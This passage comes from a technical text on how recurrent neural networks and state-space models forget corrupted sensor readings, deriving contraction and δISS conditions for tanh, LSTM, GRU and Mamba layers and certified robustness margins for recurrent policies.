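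How the adversary should distribute its budget therefore depends on how fast the network forgets. With $B = 1$, 100 steps and $\lambda = 0.5$, a single perturbation of size 1 at the last step causes an error of 1, while a perturbation of 0.1 at every step causes an error of only 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the single perturbation still causes an error of 1, but perturbing every step by 0.1 causes an error of 6.3.

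Summing the recursion over all steps also bounds the total error. If the copies start in the same state, $\sum_t d_t \le \frac{L}{1-\lambda}\sum_t \varepsilon_t$. For a single pulse of 0.1, this bound is 0.2, 1 or 10, the same as the three ceilings.

Many sensors recover gradually. Suppose a fault starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the network has $\lambda = 0.9$ and $L = 1$. The sensor is accurate to 0.01 after 45 steps, but the bound on the hidden-state error, $2(0.95^t - 0.9^t)$, rises to about 0.52 after 13 steps and takes 104 steps to fall to 0.01. *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural networks for feedback control, proves the general rule for a disturbance with a constant part and a geometrically fading part. The constant part adds a constant to the error bound. The rest of the bound fades at the network's rate or the disturbance's, whichever is slower,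 or slightly more slowly if the two rates are equal.

### The cost of overshoot

These figures are for distance in the metric. For ordinary distance, the overshoot constant $K$ multiplies the bound. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) derives this form for discrete time. In its bound for a constant disturbance, both the decaying term and the ceiling are multiplied by the condition number of the metric's weighting matrix, the ratio $M/m$ that bounds $K$.

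The factor $K$ multiplies the ceiling but adds only $\ln K/\ln(1/\lambda)$ steps to the recovery. For the earlier matrix network with both eigenvalues at 0.9, the metric gives $K = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.951$. After a pulse of 0.1, the bound reaches 0.01 at step 139, and 92 of those steps are due to $K$. The true worst-case error falls to 0.01 at step 88. A one-dimensional network that multiplies its state by 0.9 reaches the same level in 22 steps.

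### When slow forgetting comes with slow writing

The ceilings of 0.2, 1 and 10 assume that $L$ stays at 1 as $\lambda$ changes, but in many networks the two change together. For example, the running average $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + (1-\lambda)o_t$ has $L = 1-\lambda$, so its ceiling is $\varepsilon$ for every $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a pulse of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.001. The same weight applies to uncorrupted observations, so a cue that appears once also leaves a hundredth of its size in the hidden state.

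This coupling can save a guarantee where no fixed rate exists. Mamba, a recurrent sequence model, computes from each input how much of its old state to keep. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write one entry of its state as

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)c_t,$$

where both the retention factor $a_t$, between 0 and 1, and the target $c_t$ depend on the input. The model sets $a_t$ through a positive step size, and a tiny step size puts $a_t$ very close to 1. If inputs can push it arbitrarily close, no $\lambda$ below 1 covers all of them and the ceiling $L\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ is infinite.

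Suppose a corruption changes the step size by at most a factor $e^{\rho}$ and the target by at most $\eta$, and that the corrupted target never exceeds $M$ in size. Humphries and Midgley prove that $a_t$ then moves by at most $(e^\rho - 1)(1-a_t)$. Each step's new error therefore carries the same factor $1-a_t$ as the forgetting, and the error $e_t$ obeys

$$|e_t| \le a_t|e_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1).$$

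Runs with the same start stay within $E$ of each other at every length, and $E$ is 1.30 for $\rho = 0.5$, $M = 1$ and $\eta = 0$. Two constructed runs end up 0.49 apart, so no bound from these three quantities alone can be lower than that. An earlier bound by Cao and others measures the change in step size additively and grows with sequence length unless the step size has a positive lower limit. For one model that Humphries and Midgley trained on a day of stock-exchange orders, the lower limit they could prove was about $10^{-21}$, too small to help at any length they tested.

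The theorem bounds the size of an error but not how long it lasts. Once the inputs match again, the error shrinks only by the factor $a_t$ per step, so it can persist throughout a long run of tiny step sizes. Bounding the recovery time also requires a lower bound on the step size.

### From the hidden state to the action

The policy computes its action as $a_t = g(h_{t+1})$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ with respect to the metric, the action error is at most $L_g d_{t+1}$. The bounds on the hidden state, multiplied by $L_g$, therefore apply to a continuous action such as a steering angle. With $L_g = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a sustained perturbation of 0.1 gives a bound of 2 on the action error, compared with 1 for the hidden state. After a pulse of 0.1, the bound falls below 0.01 in 29 steps for the action and 22 for the hidden state.

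A discrete policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. Small errors then have no effect at all, and an error just large enough to reverse the order changes the action completely. What counts is the margin, the gap between the best score and the runner-up. If the vector of scores moves by a Euclidean distance $r$, the gap can close by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, which happens when the best score falls by $r/\sqrt2$ and the runner-up rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this rule for classifiers. For a recurrent policy it means that the action cannot change as long as

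$$\text{margin} > \sqrt2\,L_g\,d_{t+1}.$$

According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), the rule is tight when only the Lipschitz constant is known, and the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt2$ for errors in the maximum norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, cautions that a large margin gives no information about robustness without a known, small Lipschitz constant. Conversely, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 can have valid certificates close to zero if its training ignored the margin.

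A deployed policy has access only to its corrupted run, but the rule can also be applied to that run's margin. If the corrupted run's margin exceeds $\sqrt2 L_g d_{t+1}$, the clean copy would choose the same action. Computing the bound on $d_{t+1}$ requires only $\lambda$, $L$ and a limit on the perturbations, not the true observations. This fixes the failure in the corridor example, where a certifier that started from the corrupted hidden state certified a wrong turn. There $\lambda = 1$, and after five perturbations of 0.3 the error can be as large as 1.5. The corrupted hidden state is −0.5, so the clean state could have either sign and the rule gives no certificate.

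### How earlier perturbations use up the radius

Let $r = \text{margin}/(\sqrt2 L_g)$ be the state error that the choice of action can tolerate. A per-step certificate that assumes a clean hidden state covers any perturbation smaller than $r/L$. With an error $d_t$ already in the hidden state, the recursion covers only

$$\varepsilon_t < \frac{r - \lambda d_t}{L}.$$

The difference, $\lambda d_t/L$, is the part of the radius that earlier perturbations have used up. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at every step, with $L = L_g = 1$, so that $r$ is about 0.354. Under a sustained perturbation of 0.1, the largest perturbation that the certificate covers at each successive reading is:

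| Corrupted reading | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 2nd | 0.304 | 0.264 | 0.255 |
| 3rd | 0.279 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| 4th | 0.266 | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| 5th | 0.260 | 0.044 | none |

To withstand the attack, the certificate must cover perturbations of size 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the covered size levels off at 0.254, so every action is safe however long the attack lasts. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the certificate holds for four readings, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ for three. A certifier that ignored the hidden state would report 0.354 in every cell of the table.

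While the condition holds at every step, the two runs take the same actions, and the step-by-step argument for policies without memory also applies to the recurrent policy. Once the condition fails, the runs may take different actions, which can change the later true observations too. Some methods certify the total reward instead of individual actions. Wu and colleagues do this either by smoothing the whole trajectory of states as one input, which they describe as relatively loose, or by smoothing each state separately to obtain an absolute lower bound.

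### Recovery time

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, apply this kind of analysis to LSTMs that predict the behaviour of machinery. For two input sequences that agree from step $t_0$ onwards, they define recovery time as the smallest number of steps after $t_0$ from which the two outputs stay within a tolerance $e$ of each other. It is infinite if they never do. The definition requires the outputs to stay within the tolerance because an error can dip below it and rise again.

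Measured this way, recovery time depends on the input sequences and the starting state. To remove that dependence, Yoshihara and colleagues use the fact that a stable LSTM with bounded inputs keeps its state inside a bounded region. However severe the corruption was, the clean and corrupted states both lie in that region when it ends, so their distance is at most the region's diameter $D$. For a network with one layer their bound is then the first step $n$ after which

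$$\mu\,\rho^{\,n} D \le \frac{e}{\|U_y\|}$$

always holds, where $U_y$ is the matrix that turns the hidden state into the output, $\mu$ plays the part of an overshoot constant, and $\rho$ is the spectral radius of a two-by-two matrix built from the weights. The method works only if $\rho < 1$, a sufficient condition for the LSTM to be δISS. Every quantity comes from the weights and the permitted input range. The price is that a tiny pulse gets the same bound as the worst possible attack, because the calculation always starts from the full diameter.

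The size of the region affects the result through both $D$ and $\rho$. Earlier work assumed only that each entry of the LSTM's output vector lies between −1 and 1. Yoshihara and colleagues use that limit to bound the gates, then use the gate bounds to compute a tighter limit on the output, and repeat. Each round gives a smaller region and a smaller $\rho$.

The refinement was tested on 20 single-unit LSTMs with random weights. The input was constant at 0.5 except for one reading of 1.0 at step 20. Twenty rounds of refinement reduced $\rho$ by 32% on average and brought all 20 networks inside the guaranteed range. The estimated recovery times also came closer to the measured ones, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because some networks had no finite bound before refinement and the averages count them as 100 steps. Networks with one unit are also an easy case.

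The other test was a standard benchmark in which an LSTM with 22 units predicts the next water levels in two connected tanks from the pump setting and noisy level readings. Training added a penalty whenever $\rho$ exceeded $1 - \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ set between 0.1 and 0.5. Larger values of $\epsilon$ tended to shorten the recovery time and increase the prediction error. In this test, the refinement tightened the bound much less than on the random networks.

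In another comparison, Yoshihara and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and also trained networks on data with random bursts of false readings, without the penalty. At test time, they raised both level readings by 1, 5 or 9 from step 1000 to step 1010.

| Training | Mean prediction error | Measured recovery time | Proved upper bound | Peak output error, burst of 1 | Peak output error, burst of 9 |
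|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.007 | 21.3 to 24.4 | none | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| With bursts of up to 10 | 0.012 | 4.5 to 4.9 | none | 0.26 | 5.88 |
| With the penalty on $\rho$ | 0.010 | 0.86 to 1.04 | 19.32 | 0.21 | 2.80 |

The network with the penalty recovered more than 20 times as fast as the standard one, but its prediction error was about 40% higher. It also reacted more strongly while the fault lasted, and its peak error after the smallest burst was seven times that of the standard network. The penalty lowers the rate but does not constrain the sensitivity $L$. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest deriving an explicit bound on the input term of δISS as a next step, which would address this.

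### An upper limit on persistence

The proved bound for the tank network is 19 to 22 times longer than the recovery times that Yoshihara and colleagues measured. Much of that gap is expected because the proof covers every permitted input and starts from the largest possible error. A network can also fail the test and still forget. The standard LSTM had no guarantee, with a $\rho$ of about $1.5\times10^{11}$, yet it recovered from all three bursts.

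A rate $\lambda$ sets an upper limit on how long an error persists, but the actual time can be far shorter. Take $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.9h_t + o_t)$, for which $\lambda = 0.9$ and $L = 1$. If the observations are all 0, adding 0.1 to one of them shifts the hidden state by about 0.1, and the shift takes 22 steps to fall to 0.01. If the observations are all 2, the hidden state sits near 0.994, where the tanh function is almost flat. The same change then shifts the hidden state by only about 0.001, and the next update removes about 99% of that. The certified rate has to cover the slower case, so a $\lambda$ close to 1 is not evidence that a network remembers anything for long.

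The bounds can be much looser for larger models. For whole Mamba blocks, each of which contains many such entries and several other layers, Humphries and Midgley's bounds were more than five orders of magnitude higher than the largest changes that gradient-based attacks could produce. Attacks and measured recoveries give only lower limits on the worst case. For the tank network, the longest recovery in the test was 1.04 and the proof gives 19.32, so the true worst case lies between them. Yoshihara and colleagues expect both the estimate and the predictions to lose more accuracy on tasks that depend on long-term memory.

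## When standard recurrent networks contract

The bounds on accumulated error and recovery time depend on a contraction rate $\lambda$, an overshoot constant $K$ and a sensitivity $L$. For a standard recurrent network, we have to derive these constants from the weights. This is easy when the update adds the hidden state and the observation inside a fixed activation, and much harder when the network multiplies them, as gated cells do.

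### Tanh networks

The simplest trained recurrent network is

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W h_t + U o_t),$$

where tanh acts on each entry separately. Two copies with the same observation share the term $Uo_t$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so it cannot push two numbers further apart. As Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, write it out, for any two hidden states $a$ and $b$

$$\|\tanh(Wa+Uo) - \tanh(Wb+Uo)\| \le \|W(a-b)\| \le \|W\|\,\|a-b\|.$$

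If the spectral norm $\|W\|$ is below 1, the network contracts with $K=1$ and $\lambda = \|W\|$. The matrix $U$ does not affect the rate, but it does affect the sensitivity $L$, which is at most $\|U\|$.

A norm above 1 does not rule out contraction. Take as $W$ the earlier matrix with both eigenvalues at 0.5:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\| \approx 2.12.$$

The Jacobian of a tanh network is $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. If the metric's weighting $\Theta$ is also diagonal, the two can change places, so $\Theta D W\Theta^{-1} = D\,\Theta W\Theta^{-1}$ and its norm is at most $\|\Theta W \Theta^{-1}\|$. With $\Theta = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$,

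$$\Theta W\Theta^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has norm 0.61. The network therefore contracts with $\lambda = 0.61$ and $K = 10$.

Any weight above about 2.7 on the second coordinate is enough to prove contraction, and larger weights give a faster rate but a larger overshoot. Suppose $\|U\| = 1$ and a pulse of 0.1 has to fade to 0.01. A weight of 4 gives $\lambda = 0.81$ and guarantees this within 18 steps, and a weight of 10 guarantees it within 10. A weight of 100 lowers $\lambda$ to 0.51, but the bound rises to 11 steps because $K$ is now 100.

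The metric has to be diagonal because tanh can flatten some units and leave others alone. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral radius is 0.87. A linear network with this matrix contracts. In the tanh network with $U = I$, a constant observation of $(1.5, 10)$ holds the second unit at almost exactly 1. The first unit then follows $h \leftarrow \tanh(1.5h)$, which has stable states at +0.86 and −0.86. The second unit had been cancelling the growth of the first, and saturation removes that cancellation. No diagonal metric could have certified this network, since the entry 1.5 on the diagonal stays 1.5 under every diagonal rescaling.

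The example matters for echo state networks because the usual recipe for their random recurrent weights does not guarantee convergence under all observations. The recipe, described in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021), requires only a sparse matrix with a spectral radius below 1.

The matrix condition that D'Amico and colleagues use to prove δISS is the general form of the diagonal test. It asks for a positive definite matrix $P$ with

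$$W^\top P W - P \prec 0,$$

meaning that the left side is negative definite, where $P$ may have no off-diagonal entries in the rows of nonlinear units. For tanh units $P = \Theta^2$, and the condition says the same as $\|\Theta W\Theta^{-1}\| < 1$. Linear units, such as those that store past readings, may share off-diagonal entries with one another. A solver can search for $P$ efficiently because the condition is linear in it.

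D'Amico and colleagues prove that every echo state network with $\|W\|<1$ passes their test. They also give a two-neuron network that passes with a norm of 1.14, which falls to 0.90 if the first neuron is weighted about 1.7 times as heavily as the second. They compare their test with an older one that replaces the weights by their absolute values. The matrix with rows $(0.42, -0.85)$ and $(0.82, 0.36)$ passes the new test but fails the older one, because its absolute values have a spectral radius of 1.225. The matrix acts almost like a rotation, and taking absolute values removes the minus sign that keeps its powers from growing.

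### The forget gate

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a cell $c_t$ and an output $h_t$, so a guarantee has to cover both. With $W$ for weights on $h_t$, $U$ for weights on the observation and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_t + U_f o_t + b_f), & i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_t + U_i o_t + b_i),\\
p_t &= \sigma(W_p h_t + U_p o_t + b_p), & z_t &= \tanh(W_z h_t + U_z o_t + b_z),\\
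c_{t+1} &= f_t \circ c_t + i_t\circ z_t, & h_{t+1} &= p_t\circ\tanh(c_{t+1}),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ is the fraction of the old cell that survives the step.

An error in the cell is multiplied by the forget gate $f_t$ at each step, so no guaranteed contraction factor can be smaller than the largest value at which observations can hold the gate. The sigmoid is below 1 for every finite input but approaches it quickly. If the largest possible input to the gate is 3, the gate can reach 0.953 and an error halves in about 14 steps. If the largest input is 5, halving takes about 103 steps. If the observations are unbounded, the gate can come arbitrarily close to 1 and no single rate covers all sequences. All the LSTM conditions below therefore assume bounded observations, which a designer can enforce by clipping.

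Let $\bar f$ be the largest value the forget gate can reach. Because $|i_t\circ z_t|$ never exceeds 1, the cell entries stay below $1/(1-\bar f)$, which is about 21 for $\bar f = 0.953$. This bound matters because the hidden state also feeds the gate. Two copies of the network with slightly different $h_t$ have slightly different forget gates, and the effect on the cell is the gate difference times the cell's content, so a small gate error has a larger effect when the cell entries are large.

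Miller and Hardt bound each of these effects in the maximum norm, using the fact that the slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4. With $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix, they prove contraction when

$$\|W_i\|_\infty,\ \|W_p\|_\infty < 1-\bar f, \qquad \|W_z\|_\infty \le \tfrac14(1-\bar f), \qquad \|W_f\|_\infty < (1-\bar f)^2.$$

The square in the last condition comes from the cell's content.

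| Largest input to the forget gate | $\bar f$ | Half-life of a cell error at $\bar f$ (steps) | Limit on $\|W_z\|_\infty$ | Limit on $\|W_f\|_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.2 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 14 | 0.012 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 103 | 0.0017 | 0.000045 |

Under Miller and Hardt's conditions, which they call fairly restrictive, a cell that can hold its content for 14 steps must have almost no feedback into its forget gate. They prove only for the maximum norm that the distance between states shrinks at every step. In the Euclidean norm, their proof allows the distance to grow at first, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of state entries, and they leave open whether it shrinks at every step.

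### A test for the cell and output together

A less demanding test follows the errors in the cell and the output separately. The δISS theorem in *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019), by Terzi and others, led to such a condition for LSTMs with one layer, and *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extends the theory to several. Yoshihara and colleagues restate the one-layer condition as the starting case of their own. Let bars denote the largest size each quantity can reach, and let $E^c_t$ and $E^h_t$ be the distances between the cells and outputs of two copies with the same observations. Then

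$$\begin{aligned}
E^c_{t+1} &\le \bar f\,E^c_t + \alpha\,E^h_t, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14\|W_f\|\,\bar c + \bar i\,\|W_z\| + \tfrac14\|W_i\|\,\bar z,\\
E^h_{t+1} &\le \bar p\,E^c_{t+1} + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|W_p\|\,E^h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The three parts of $\alpha$ are the error's routes from the output into the cell, through the forget gate, the candidate $z_t$ and the input gate. Substituting the first line into the second gives a two-by-two matrix that carries the pair of errors forward:

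$$\begin{pmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar p\,\bar f & \bar p\,\alpha + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|W_p\| \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix is below 1, both errors vanish geometrically and the LSTM is δISS. The eigenvalues are enough here because the same nonnegative matrix bounds the errors at every step. This condition allows one error to strongly affect the other if the reverse effect is weak enough, which separate limits on each weight matrix do not allow.

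Every entry in the matrix depends on how large the output $h_t$ can be, because $h_t$ feeds every gate. Terzi's version bounds each entry of $h_t$ by 1 in absolute value, and the refinement by Yoshihara and colleagues tightens that bound with each iteration. Each iteration gives an invariant set, a region the state cannot leave once inside, and each set lies within the previous one.

A single-unit LSTM shows the effect. Suppose every weight on the observation is 0.5, every weight on $h_t$ is 0.35, there are no biases, and observations lie between −1 and 1.

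| Round | Limit used for $\lvert h_t\rvert$ | $\bar f$ | $\bar c$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.701 | 1.62 | 1.040 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 1.28 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.669 | 1.22 | 0.954 |
| Limit | 0.557 | 0.667 | 1.20 | 0.950 |

The network fails Terzi's condition, but a single round of refinement certifies it. It misses the conditions of Miller and Hardt by a wide margin, since they would require $W_f$ below 0.09 and $W_z$ below 0.075 here, and both are 0.35.

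The refined guarantee applies only to states that start inside the chosen invariant set. Yoshihara and colleagues don't consider this a practical limitation, because LSTMs usually start at zero, which lies in every such set. The corrupted readings must also stay within the observation limit, or they can push the state out of the set.

Even the refined value is loose. If the network above receives a constant observation of 1, small errors are multiplied by about 0.73 per step in the long run, so their half-life is about 2 steps. The certified factor of 0.95 guarantees only a half-life of 13 or 14 steps. Most of the gap comes from pairing each quantity's largest value with the steepest slope of its activation. The cell reaches 1.2 only where the slope of tanh is 0.3, but the bound uses a slope of 1. In layers with many units, a matrix norm also assumes that the errors line up in the worst direction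 at every step.

Miller and Hardt measured how close trained LSTMs come to the worst case. They took language models that did not meet their conditions, ran them on input sequences from the data, and used gradient ascent to search for the pairs of hidden states that stayed furthest apart. The distance between the states shrank over blocks of about 80 steps for a character-level model and about 100 for a word-level model. Like other measurements on clean data, these figures don't guarantee that the distance will shrink on corrupted inputs.

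### Gated recurrent units

The GRU, a simpler gated cell, has one state vector and no separate cell:

$$h_{t+1} = u_t\circ h_t + (1-u_t)\circ \tanh\big(W_z(r_t\circ h_t) + U_z o_t + b_z\big).$$

In a GRU, the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of it is used to compute the new candidate. Both are sigmoids of $h_t$ and $o_t$. Each entry of the new state is a weighted average of the corresponding old entry and a tanh value, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, whereas an LSTM's cell values can grow large.

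Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a one-layer GRU that starts in this range and receives observations between −1 and 1 is δISS if

$$\underbrace{\|W_z\|_\infty\left(\tfrac14\|W_r\|_\infty + \bar r\right)}_{q} \;<\; 1 - \frac{1+\bar z}{4(1-\bar u)}\,\|W_u\|_\infty,$$

where $\bar z$ is the largest size of the tanh value. An error reaches the next state by three routes. The old state passes on at most a fraction $\bar u$ of it, the candidate contributes at most $(1-\bar u)q$, and the change in the update gate itself adds at most $\frac14(1+\bar z)\|W_u\|_\infty$. The condition is equivalent to the statement that these three numbers sum to less than 1, and their sum is a contraction rate in the maximum norm.

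If $\bar u = 0.953$ and $q = 0.5$, the sum is 0.976 even without feedback from the state into the update gate, so the guaranteed half-life is about 29 steps. With $\bar z$ close to 1, adding such feedback keeps the sum below 1 only while $\|W_u\|_\infty$ is below 0.047. As with the LSTM, the condition allows only weak feedback when a gate can stay open for long. Bonassi and colleagues warn that their condition might be very conservative, particularly in the version that covers states starting outside the range from −1 to 1. They also derive layer-by-layer conditions for GRUs with several layers.

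### Conditions that prove less than contraction

Some stability results for gated networks rule out unbounded states but not lasting memories of an error. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, prove that an LSTM layer with bounded observations is ISS if

$$\bar f + \bar i\,\|W_z\|_\infty < 1.$$

The condition is easy to check and, unlike Terzi's corresponding ISS test, does not include the output gate. But ISS does not require two runs to converge. The condition also has no separate term for $W_i$ or $W_f$, so it places almost no limit on feedback into the forget gate.

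A single-unit LSTM can meet the condition and still have two stable states. Let $W_z = 0$, so that the condition holds for any finite forget-gate weights. Set $W_f = 10$ and $b_f = -5$, let the output gate be 0.993, and let the term $i_t z_t$ add 0.1 to the cell at every step. If the output is near 0.1, the forget gate is nearly closed, so the cell and the output both stay near 0.1. If the output is near 0.99, the forget gate stays at 0.993, the cell grows to about 14, and the output remains at 0.99. Two copies that start in different states can therefore receive identical observations forever and never converge. This network fails the δISS test because of the term $\frac14\|W_f\|\bar c$.

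Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, tried to bring GRUs into a less conservative framework. Lur'e theory, an older branch of control theory, treats a system as a linear part in feedback with a fixed nonlinearity that acts on one number at a time. The analyst can then use detailed facts about the shape of that nonlinearity, such as limits on its slope. A gate multiplies two signals, and the difference between two such products is

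$$u\,h - u'h' = u\,(h-h') + h'\,(u-u').$$

The second term grows with the size of $h'$, so the product has no slope limit of its own. Hilgert and Schwung show that the standard GRU and LSTM do not fit the theory for this reason. They propose a modified gated cell whose update does fit, and report that it predicts as accurately as the standard cells on a NASA benchmark. They certify that the cell, together with a controller and the machine it controls, is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that it returns to one equilibrium. For a nonlinear network, this does not imply that any two runs with the same changing observations converge.

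### Projection and penalties

Ordinary gradient descent does not guarantee any of these conditions. Miller and Hardt enforce their conditions by projection. After each gradient step on a tanh network, they compute the singular values of $W$ and reduce any that are 1 or more to below 1. For an LSTM, they rescale the rows of the weight matrices and the inputs. The network therefore meets the condition throughout training. Accuracy was largely unaffected on some of their tasks, but the projected LSTMs did worse at language modelling.

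Projecting onto a conservative condition also changes networks that already contract. The first $W$ in this section contracts, but its largest singular value is 2.12, so the projection would cut the strong connection between its two units to less than half its strength. A projection that used the diagonal metric would leave the matrix unchanged, but training would then have to find a metric along with the weights.

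The conditions for gated cells combine many weights in one nonlinear inequality, which makes projection awkward. Bonassi and colleagues add a term to the training loss that grows when the network violates the inequality. Common software can minimize such a loss without any support for constraints. De Carli and colleagues use the form

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + w\sum_{\text{layers}}\max\big(\bar f + \bar i\,\|W_z\|_\infty - 1 + m,\ 0\big),$$

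where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty and $m$ is a safety margin. A penalty only discourages violations, and the optimizer may accept one in exchange for a better fit. De Carli and colleagues therefore check the condition at regular intervals during training and save a set of weights only if it passes and the error on held-out data has improved. With an inequality that proves δISS in place of theirs, the same procedure would produce a network that forgets.

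### Stacks of linear recurrences

Several recent sequence models leave the nonlinearity out of the recurrence. Each layer updates its state by

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, and the nonlinear functions sit between layers. In the linear recurrent unit (LRU) and in S5, a simplified state-space layer, $A$ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. An entry $a$ multiplies one coordinate of the state, so the layer contracts exactly when every $|a| < 1$. Then $K = 1$ and $\lambda$ is the largest $|a|$. There is no gap between the test and the truth, unlike with gated cells.

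The LRU writes each entry as $a = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta)$. Its absolute value is $\exp(-e^\nu)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every real $\nu$, so gradient descent can change $\nu$ and $\theta$ without a projection or a penalty. S5 starts from a differential equation with eigenvalue $s$ and a time step $\Delta$, which gives $a = e^{s\Delta}$. This lies inside the unit circle whenever the real part of $s$ is negative, which the designer has to enforce.

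A stack of such layers contracts if each layer does and the functions between them have bounded slope. After a fault ends, the bottom layer receives the same input in both copies and its error fades. The layer above receives different inputs while that error lasts, so it settles later. If both layers have rate $\lambda$ and the connection has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, a bottom error $d$ produces an error of up to $\ell\,t\,\lambda^{t-1}d$ in the upper layer after $t$ steps. The stack contracts at any rate slightly slower than $\lambda$, with a larger $K$. The earlier matrix network with entries 0.9, 10 and 0.9 is such a stack, with $\ell = 10$.

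Depth makes the overshoot much worse. In a network of four layers that each multiply their state by 0.9 and add the state of the layer below, an error of 1 in the bottom layer grows to 236 in the top layer after 29 steps and doesn't fall below 1 until step 123. Each layer can amplify a sustained error by a factor of 10, and these gains multiply, so a sustained error at the input can grow 10,000-fold. If each layer instead multiplies its input by 0.1, as a running average does, each gain is 1 and so is their product.

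Gates between the layers remove the slope limit. A gated linear unit multiplies one signal by the sigmoid of another. Suppose the bottom layer has two entries, $x$ and $y$, that halve at each step, and the upper layer receives $x\,\sigma(y)$. Two copies start at $x=0$, one with $y=0$ and the other with $y=1$, and the next observation sets $x$ to 1,000. After that step $y$ is 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other, so the upper layer receives 500 and 622 respectively. The starting distance of 1 has become 122, and a larger observation would increase it further. No $K$ works for all observations, so this stack is not contracting in the strict sense, though each of its recurrences is. If the observations are bounded, so is $x$, and the guarantee holds again with a $K$ that depends on the bound.

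Selective layers such as Mamba go further and let the input set the retention factor itself. Consider a single layer

$$h_{t+1} = a(u_t)\,h_t + v_t$$

with a two-part observation $(u_t, v_t)$ and a retention factor between 0.5 and 0.9. Two copies that receive the same observations approach each other by at least the factor 0.9 per step, so the layer contracts with $K = 1$. But suppose $v_t$ is always 1 and a corrupted $u_t$ holds the factor at 0.9 instead of 0.5. The state settles at 10 instead of 2. With $v_t = 1{,}000$ it settles at 10,000 instead of 2,000. The corruption of $u_t$ is the same size in both cases, so no function of that size alone can bound the error, and the layer is not δISS. It forgets corruption at a known rate once the corruption stops, but without a bound on $v_t$ there is no limit on the damage in the meantime. The bound by Humphries and Midgley avoids the problem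 because it includes $M$, the limit on the size of the target.

### Networks assembled from contracting parts

The argument for stacks also works for networks of networks, as long as no part feeds back into an earlier one. D'Amico and colleagues prove for their class that if every network in a series passes the matrix test, the whole series passes too. Networks certified separately can therefore be connected in series without another proof.

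Feedback between the parts changes this. Suppose two networks contract at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the first passes on errors to the second with strength at most $\ell_{21}$, and the second to the first with strength at most $\ell_{12}$. The pair of errors then obeys

$$\begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2\end{pmatrix}_{t+1} \le \begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1 & \ell_{12}\\ \ell_{21} & \lambda_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2\end{pmatrix}_t,$$

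and both vanish if $\ell_{12}\,\ell_{21} < (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)$. The LSTM test has the same structure, with the cell and the output as the two parts. For rates of 0.8 the product of the connections must stay below 0.04, so connections of 0.2 each are too strong, while 2 in one direction and 0.01 in the other are allowed.

That test counts only the strength of the connections. Their signs can help. Let two units each multiply their state by 0.8, and let each also add $c$ times the other's state. The combined matrix has norm $0.8 + c$, so the pair contracts only for $c$ below 0.2. If one of the connections has the opposite sign, the matrix is

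$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & c \\ -c & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and its norm is $\sqrt{0.64 + c^2}$. The pair now contracts for any $c$ below 0.6. What the first unit adds to the error of the second, the second partly takes back from the first.

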